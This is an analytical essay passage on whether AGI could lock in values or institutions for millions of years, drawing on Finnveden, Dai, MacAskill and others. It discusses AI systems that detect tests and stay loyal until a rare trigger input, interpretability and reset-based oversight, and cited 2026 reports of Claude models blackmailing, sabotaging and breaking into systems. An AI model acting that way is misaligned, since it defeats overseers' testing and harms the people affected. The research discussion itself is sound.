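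Finnveden and colleagues add that many human regimes are quite stable even though their officials are far from fully loyal, and that an institution that began with loyal officials would have a much easier task. This argument is reasonable for routine administration, but human regimes are much weaker evidence about the judge, because none has had to apply its founding principles for anything like a million years.

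### Testing and interpretability

Before trusting an AI system, the institution could test it in simulations of situations it might face, including rare crises in which disloyalty would matter most. For example, the institution might simulate an attempt by the linked citizens to take over the government and see whether the system reports it. Testers at least as capable as the system should be able to spot any clue that would reveal to it that it was being tested. A system more capable than its testers would be harder to test, but many fast testers working together might match one that was only slightly more capable.

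Tests cannot cover every situation. Long experiences take a lot of computation to simulate, and some inputs are easy to recognise but almost impossible to produce in advance, such as the factors of certain enormous numbers. A disloyal system could behave well until it received such an input. Current models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it seems. The institution could supervise a system whenever something unprecedented happened, and could reset the testers too if exposure to the same material seemed to have changed them.

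Interpretability, or methods for reading what a system is computing from its internal states, might fill some of these gaps. It could show why a system behaved well, or whether the system was trying to work out if it was being tested. Testers might even make the system believe that a test was real and see what it did. They could also monitor a few internal signs that its goals were changing without hearing the argument behind the change, so that the argument couldn't persuade them.

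All of this requires AI systems that people or other AI systems can understand. Finnveden and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI explained one small part of an image-recognition network in great detail. Humans could not do this for a whole large network, but AI systems might. Using numbers they admit are invented, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that a human-level system could understand 50,000 of a network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, in 50 days. At that rate, one system would need about 2.7 million years to understand a trillion parameters, but a million copies could finish in under three years. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote enough resources could eventually have highly transparent AGI. Knowing what each part does is still not enough to know what goals the whole system would pursue in an unfamiliar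 situation.

### Halting philosophy

All of these methods might fail on some questions. The copies of the judge might never agree about the linked citizens, or every supervisor might conclude that studying the implant corrupts the judge. A sufficiently cautious institution could then stop investigating and choose an answer that was safe but probably not the best, such as banning the implant. It could also train simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome arguments so that nobody else encountered them.

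At the extreme, an institution could stop all philosophy that might change its values, and prevent everyone else from doing any. Even an incoherent set of values could then survive, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. To avoid ever facing new dilemmas, the institution could also stop technological and social change, but if it did so too soon, it could never leave Earth.

Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions that keep pursuing philosophical questions might all eventually come to behave in much the same way, wherever they started. This could happen if there are moral facts for them to discover, or if they accept *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the idea that in a vast universe each agent has reason to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does, even without any contact. The claim that many different values could be made to last would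 then hold only for institutions that refused to pursue certain questions. The authors hope that few would refuse.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI and philosophy, doubted that refusal would work. His example, from the discussion that Finnveden and colleagues started, is a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the most pleasure and the least suffering. It fills space with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a new design that seems twice as efficient. But the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in this civilisation, and the new design actually maximises something else. The civilisation adopts the design and abandons its original goal, believing that it is serving that goal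 better.

Resets and votes would not help, since a fresh copy of the judge and all the voters would have the same flaw. Dai did not see how to design a filter that reliably blocks such arguments. The civilisation might instead lock in a specific design of hedonium, but that design could already be poor. A mistaken argument could also still mislead the civilisation about how to produce more of it, for example by persuading it to bargain with imagined civilisations elsewhere in the multiverse. Dai hoped that people would one day understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI systems without such flaws, but he had no argument that this was feasible.

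Finnveden broadly agreed. He said that civilisations that keep thinking about their values cannot be sure their thinking is correct, and that all reasonable civilisations should want to do some of this thinking. He claimed only that they could remove the other sources of instability. He guessed that competent civilisations would probably reach correct answers where such answers exist, because they could repeat the reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review it. He was less hopeful about civilisations attached to their current views. On the filter, he said a civilisation could be "unreasonably conservative", with most AI systems doing narrow jobs, a few working on technology and none doing anything like ethics or philosophy, though he thought this was a bad idea.

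Riedel asked whether Dai's point was really about desirability, since the report argues mainly for feasibility. Dai answered that if the only workable method of lock-in destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, that would matter more than its feasibility. He then conceded that this might be unfair, because he already found lock-in clearly feasible for anyone willing to accept extreme losses. He wanted to know whether it could be done with acceptable losses. He also asked how an institution could halt philosophy while technology advanced, since using a new technology safely often requires answering philosophical questions.

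Neither Finnveden nor Riedel answered this last question in the thread, though it is a good one. The implant is an engineering invention, but it raises the philosophical problem of whether a million linked people are one voter. The institution must answer that, ban the implant or halt technological progress too. Dai's concession leaves intact the claim that lock-in is feasible. There is much less support for the more attractive possibility of an institution that keeps learning and growing while its original values stay fixed.

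### Evidence from 2026

The remedies depend on two abilities, giving AI systems chosen values and reading what goes on inside them, and AI developers had learned more about both by 2026. The results on values are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which Anthropic's Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They first trained one model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in similar situations, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about 1%.

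That is encouraging for anyone who wants AI systems to apply old principles to new situations. The improvements also survived further training, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it hardly tests whether values survive unrelated learning. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution that finds a fault could usually correct it. However, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like those in the test improved the score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits, so an institution that repaired its judge this way might only hide the fault. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action, and that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved. Lock-in is possible without superintelligence, but it requires confidence about how AI systems would behave in rare situations.

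A system can also behave well in training while its values remain unsettled. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems in several incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blames weak security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is the sort of shared flaw that worried Dai, because a panel of identical judges could all have it.

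Interpretability has advanced, although two leading teams have become less ambitious in the short term. Cammarata, whose earlier work the report cites, argued in October 2026 that networks are much easier to read than most researchers had thought. He calls this a working hypothesis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. A 2023 project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, but it used a different measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give his view some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

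Being able to interpret individual neurons is not enough to understand a model, however. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment they process. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A supervisor looking for disloyalty would have to understand how all of these neurons work together.

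In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that his team had moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason he gave was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes internal monitoring more urgent. He also wanted interpretability to help developers anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams were choosing work that would be useful soon, so their decisions provide little evidence about what a rich institution could achieve in a century.

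Finnveden and colleagues rely on cheap AI labour, which has already begun to help with alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already existed for these faults, so the agents could measure their progress. No benchmark can yet show whether a ruling on linked voters, made after thousands of years of learning, is still what the founders would have wanted.

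## When lasting stability would be good or dangerous, and whether anyone would build it

Finnveden and colleagues devote only about three of their forty pages to whether a highly stable institution would be good and whether people would choose to build one. They list considerations on both questions but do not estimate the probability of the outcome. William MacAskill goes further, arguing that events within the lifetimes of people alive today are fairly likely to have effects that last about as long as civilisation.

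### What might be worth making permanent

Some kinds of lock-in would be existential catastrophes, meaning that they would permanently destroy most of the future's potential value. The locked-in values might include something repugnant, such as a demand for cruelty. They might also leave out something valuable because a society fails to recognize its value and is too inflexible ever to discover the mistake.

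But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good to make a few things true for a very long time, such as respect for basic human rights. Some stability may also be the only lasting protection against bad lock-in. A society open to every change could be taken over by people who would then prevent any further change, and over a long enough period somebody is likely to try. In a footnote to *The Precipice*, Toby Ord suggested the principle of locking in the minimisation of lock-in. Because Ord defines lock-in by what people are able to change, his principle would protect their options even if everyone could predict their choices.

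Finnveden and colleagues' middle position is an institution that resists all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They call this "plausibly good". An election could change the institution's policies, but a coup or a slow drift among its AI officials could not. It would need some of the same procedures as an institution that enforced a single creed forever, so progress towards one is also progress towards the other.

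### A constitution enforced by AGI

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution indefinitely. It would take four steps:

1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give this AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI could run the country itself, or every military and police system could obey the constitution and consult the AGI about unclear cases.
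3. Store copies of the AGI in several places.
4. Reload the original AGI from time to time, to check that the working systems still have their original goals after years of learning.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

The same four steps would preserve either a constitution that forbids all amendment or one that allows it. Suppose the founders write that every adult human has one vote and that AI systems are equipment, with no claim to good treatment. They could make both clauses permanent, or they could let two-thirds of the voters amend anything.

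| | Permanent clauses | Amendable by a two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|
| What can still change | Ordinary laws, within the clauses | Everything, including the voting rules |
| Who can change it | Voters can change the laws, but nobody can change the clauses | Two-thirds of human voters |
| Which errors people can correct | Bad laws, but no error in the clauses | Any error that two-thirds of voters recognise and want to correct |
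| Main danger | A founding mistake lasts as long as the institution | One vote can abolish voting |

A century later, researchers establish that some of the AI systems can suffer. Under the permanent version, the reloaded AGI correctly reports that the founders meant to treat AI systems as equipment, and it enforces their intention. Better error correction or a more loyal judge would only make the mistake last longer. Under the amendable version, the citizens can protect the AI systems, but only if enough citizens care about beings who have no vote.

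This clause is a likely place for a founding mistake, because the institution's own methods depend on it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. AI systems might also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and then the institution itself might be a moral catastrophe, however good its laws were. They leave this question open, but point out that what harms a very different kind of mind may differ a lot from what harms a human, so engineers might be able to design AI systems that these practices would not harm. They add that people need to know whether unscrupulous actors could build such an institution, whatever the ethics turn out to be.

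That is a fair defence of studying feasibility, but it does not help the middle position much. The founders of an institution that exists to protect rights would need to know whether it violated the rights of its own guards, but they would have to choose its methods before anyone had a settled answer. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists the rights of AI systems among the questions where people do not yet have the wisdom to know what the right decision is.

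### Problems with leaving it to the voters

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider a coalition of democracies that builds AGI together and ends up governing the world. If each person had one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could seize power by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore fix each country's share of the votes in advance, but they concede that the shares could eventually become very disproportionate as populations changed. Making the voting rule permanent would preserve that unfairness, but if it could be amended, the first bloc with enough votes could rewrite it in its own favour.

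Somebody may also choose the voters' values. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose preferences people have designed, and that parents will probably be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator might then need no surveillance, because the population would have been designed to support the regime. A democracy could also fix its own values this way. If moral progress depends on new generations who see things differently, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did, parents who pass on their own norms exactly would end it, and nobody would want to use the amendment procedure even though it still existed.

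A new technology could also make it impossible for the institution to keep power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone all at once, as Finnveden and colleagues warn. Suppose that most citizens come to rely on a new AI adviser, and it persuades them to replace the constitution with rule by the adviser. The AGI that enforces the constitution has three options:

- It can let the citizens abolish the constitution, and so lose power.
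- It can overrule them, and so stop obeying the population.
- It can restrict the adviser, and so interfere with how people form their beliefs.

The AGI must overrule the citizens if the constitution is permanent and step aside if they can amend it. Even a seemingly mild compromise, such as restricting the adviser, requires somebody to decide which influences inform voters and which corrupt them, and whoever decides that has some control over every later vote. Before an institution can be stable against everything except voting, its founders must define what counts as the voters' own decision, and they might define it badly.

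MacAskill proposes making early commitments explicitly temporary. Major new laws and institutions would lapse unless people reauthorised them after a set period, such as 20 years. The period could also be a set amount of computation, to allow for AI systems that do a great deal of thinking in a short time. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. MacAskill cites the success of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

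An expiry date also has a drawback. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse points out that whichever side is stronger when the agreement expires can demand better terms. Both sides may therefore race to become stronger, and the agreement may collapse before it expires. Moorhouse is writing about great powers, but the same could happen between parties or regions that share a constitution.

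AI companies can currently amend the documents they call constitutions, which set out how a model should behave. Lawfare counts the ability to update them regularly among the features that make them useful for governing AI. But it also matters who can amend them. MacAskill and Hadshar think the most obvious arrangement for the first AGI project would give its governing board the final say over unclear cases and over changes to the constitution. If that project came to rule the world, the board could change the constitution at any time, and nobody else would have a vote.

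### Why people might build one

Finnveden and colleagues begin with a general reason to expect some kind of stability. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. A chance of 0.1% a year comes to about 10% over a century, 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand.

The yearly chance might not stay fixed. If it were 0.1% for the first century and then halved every century, the total chance would never rise above about 18%. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if stable states that once seemed fairly likely have become permanently very unlikely, then something about society has already stabilised. The reply works, but it shows how little the argument establishes, because both a permanent tyranny and a world that reliably avoided every kind of tyranny would fit its conclusion.

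"AGI and Lock-in" describes several specific motives for seeking lasting stability. Some rulers have wanted lasting influence. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and built monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments. People other than tyrants might want stability too. Libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with individuals, and people with no firm view of the future might want to guarantee their descendants good conditions for deliberation. Many groups could also agree that certain things must never happen, such as the use of a weapon that could end civilisation.

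Stability might cost a lot, but a society with AGI could be extremely rich. People who value each extra unit of wealth less than the last could pay for stability and still live in great luxury. People who want as much as possible of some good thing, no matter when it comes, would have even more reason to pay, because most of the resources they care about are in space and they would want to ensure that future generations use them well.

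Fear, like ambition, could lead people to build lasting institutions. Computer hardware sends signals far faster than human neurons do, and if AGI sped up technological change, wars and shifts of power in proportion, people could live through many upheavals in a single year. Even leaders who only wanted to be safe until they died of old age might then need much more stable institutions than exist today. Once they had set up central enforcement of treaties and constant testing of important AI systems, making the arrangement last many times longer might take little extra effort. Finnveden and colleagues allow that it might instead require more resources in other ways.

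### Treaties between rivals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider disagreement among powerful actors a much bigger obstacle to lasting stability than cost. Two rivals may both prefer a compromise to war but fail to agree on one, because neither can trust the other to honour it after the balance of power shifts. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that AGI could solve it. The rivals could jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold the compromise, and give them the military power to enforce it.

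MacAskill develops this into AGI-enforced treaties. Two countries could each follow the four steps, provided each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI was aligned with the treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a country could bind itself alone, for example by irrevocably committing to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction even if doing so would greatly harm the country itself.

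Moorhouse's example shows why rivals might want a treaty. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources. They expect that one of them will eventually take almost everything, leaving the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1, and they think each is equally likely to win. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would give it 5,000. The best time to agree is while the odds are even, because a country that is almost sure to win has much less reason to share.

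This is an argument against waiting, and it conflicts with the advice to keep all early commitments temporary. As a partial remedy, Moorhouse suggests that the parties could agree to let a future AI model void their deal. The model could do so if it found that the deal was badly conceived, given what the parties could have known when they made it, but not merely because one of them lost the gamble.

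Enforcement is harder to arrange. The two powers could grow in step and punish each other's small violations, as in past arms-control treaties, but this fails if one side can secretly develop a technology that gives it a decisive advantage. Each side could instead install AI systems that enforce the treaty against itself, but the other side would have to confirm that the systems do this. Moorhouse's most ambitious option is a joint military force under AI systems bound to the treaty. In the past, no country could have trusted a world police force, because there would have been too much to gain by capturing it, but AI systems designed by both sides might be tamper-proof and easy to verify. He is unsure whether such a deal would work, though he is more hopeful than not.

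### From ten years to for ever

A dominant actor could build up to a million years of stability in stages. Finnveden and colleagues expect that it might first secure a few decades, then extend this to a few centuries as it gained experience with stable AI. Its leaders could also decide gradually what to lock in, so there might be no single moment when lock-in happened.

MacAskill calls the point at which this process becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a world government first secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to make another 20 years very likely, then uses those to secure 40 more, and so on. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he warns that bad lock-in could happen this way without anyone having a long-term plan. He even thinks the American founders may already have succeeded in locking in their liberal values, which have survived for more than two centuries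 in modified form. Those values could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds them into AGI-enforced institutions. This example favours the middle position, since the US Constitution has lasted while remaining open to amendment.

How the risk changes from term to term matters more than the doubling of the terms' length. Seventeen terms, starting at 10 years and doubling each time, would cover about 1.3 million years. A government with a 90% chance of surviving each term would have about a 17% chance of surviving all of them. If its risk of failure instead started at 10% and halved with each term, the chance would be about 81%. The government therefore has to use each term to make the next one safer as well as longer. AGI might make that possible, but historical regimes that merely held on to power for a while are not evidence that it would.

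MacAskill estimates that, overall, the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. A fall of a third could mean that the century's events are certain to shift those odds to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other, or that they have a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise change nothing. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. The figure is a judgement, not the result of a model. It also covers developments such as space settlement and immortality, so it is not an estimate of how likely anyone is to build an AGI-enforced institution.

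### How much depends on a dominant power

MacAskill thinks that one power is reasonably likely to become dominant in the decades after AGI. He and Hadshar say that the first project to build AGI might quickly use it to develop superintelligence, and might gain a large enough lead to disarm every other military. Progress would have to be very fast, last a long time and stay concentrated in that project. Other countries might stop it by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until they received access to the AI. A private company would be the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government could take control of it first.

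One person might then control the dominant power. In a 2017 email quoted in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI warned Elon Musk against any arrangement that would let him become a dictator. MacAskill thinks a dictator could later give up power or reflect deeply on what to do with it, but probably would not, because dictators need not listen to opposing arguments and are more likely than most people to be cruel or narcissistic.

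Without a dominant power, the four steps could still keep a country's AI officials loyal, but they could not stop another country from conquering it. A treaty might prevent that, and so might *defence dominance*, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to take. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found new methods. MacAskill thinks that advanced technology could make the advantage permanent, especially between star systems, and that the first groups to claim those systems might then keep them indefinitely.

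The argument therefore needs either one country that rules the others or something that takes its place. A joint army strong enough to deter both the United States and China would be close to a dominant institution, although it would serve a treaty rather than a nation. Only defence dominance would leave power divided, and it depends on the physics of future weapons, about which little is known.

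### Doubts about radical lock-in

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, expressed scepticism about lock-in when commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024), which shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. He argued that civilisation has never had much central control over its values, and that cultural and evolutionary forces could push them far from where they started even if people aligned AI. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, replied that the groups in power could now be immortal, citing "AGI and Lock-in". Barnett answered that he did not expect groups to stay roughly unchanged and equally powerful over very long periods. He considered the radical scenarios plausible but unlikely, though he thought that some forms of lock-in were likely and that AGI could make them more so.

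Barnett wrote this more than a year before MacAskill's essay, which in effect replies to the historical part of the argument. MacAskill agrees that values have been in constant flux but thinks that AGI would remove the causes. He also gives many examples of rulers who tried to entrench their beliefs. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. Such cases are good evidence that rulers would want lock-in, but they also support Barnett's view that wanting it has rarely been enough. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much AGI would change what rulers can do.

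Earlier in the same discussion, Barnett argued that AI systems and humans would probably compromise, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than trade. Wei Dai asked how the humans could know that the AI systems would not take everything later, when they were stronger. Even if the AI systems proposed a workable guarantee, the humans might be unable to tell it from a trick. The same problem arises with AGI-enforced treaties whenever the people who must approve them cannot check the technology themselves.

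Barnett also leaned against trying to make lock-in more likely. He feared that delaying AI for a century of alignment research, partly to make lock-in more achievable, would restrict innovation and let institutions rot on a large scale. Stagnation would make a locked-in future worse but no less stable, and Finnveden and colleagues already accept that a stagnant civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth. Rot could also make lock-in less feasible by bringing the institution down, but Barnett does not explain how it would spread through AI systems that the institution can restore from exact copies. The danger seems greater for the rules and procedures that connect those systems, since restoring an old copy does not fix a procedure that no longer suits the world.
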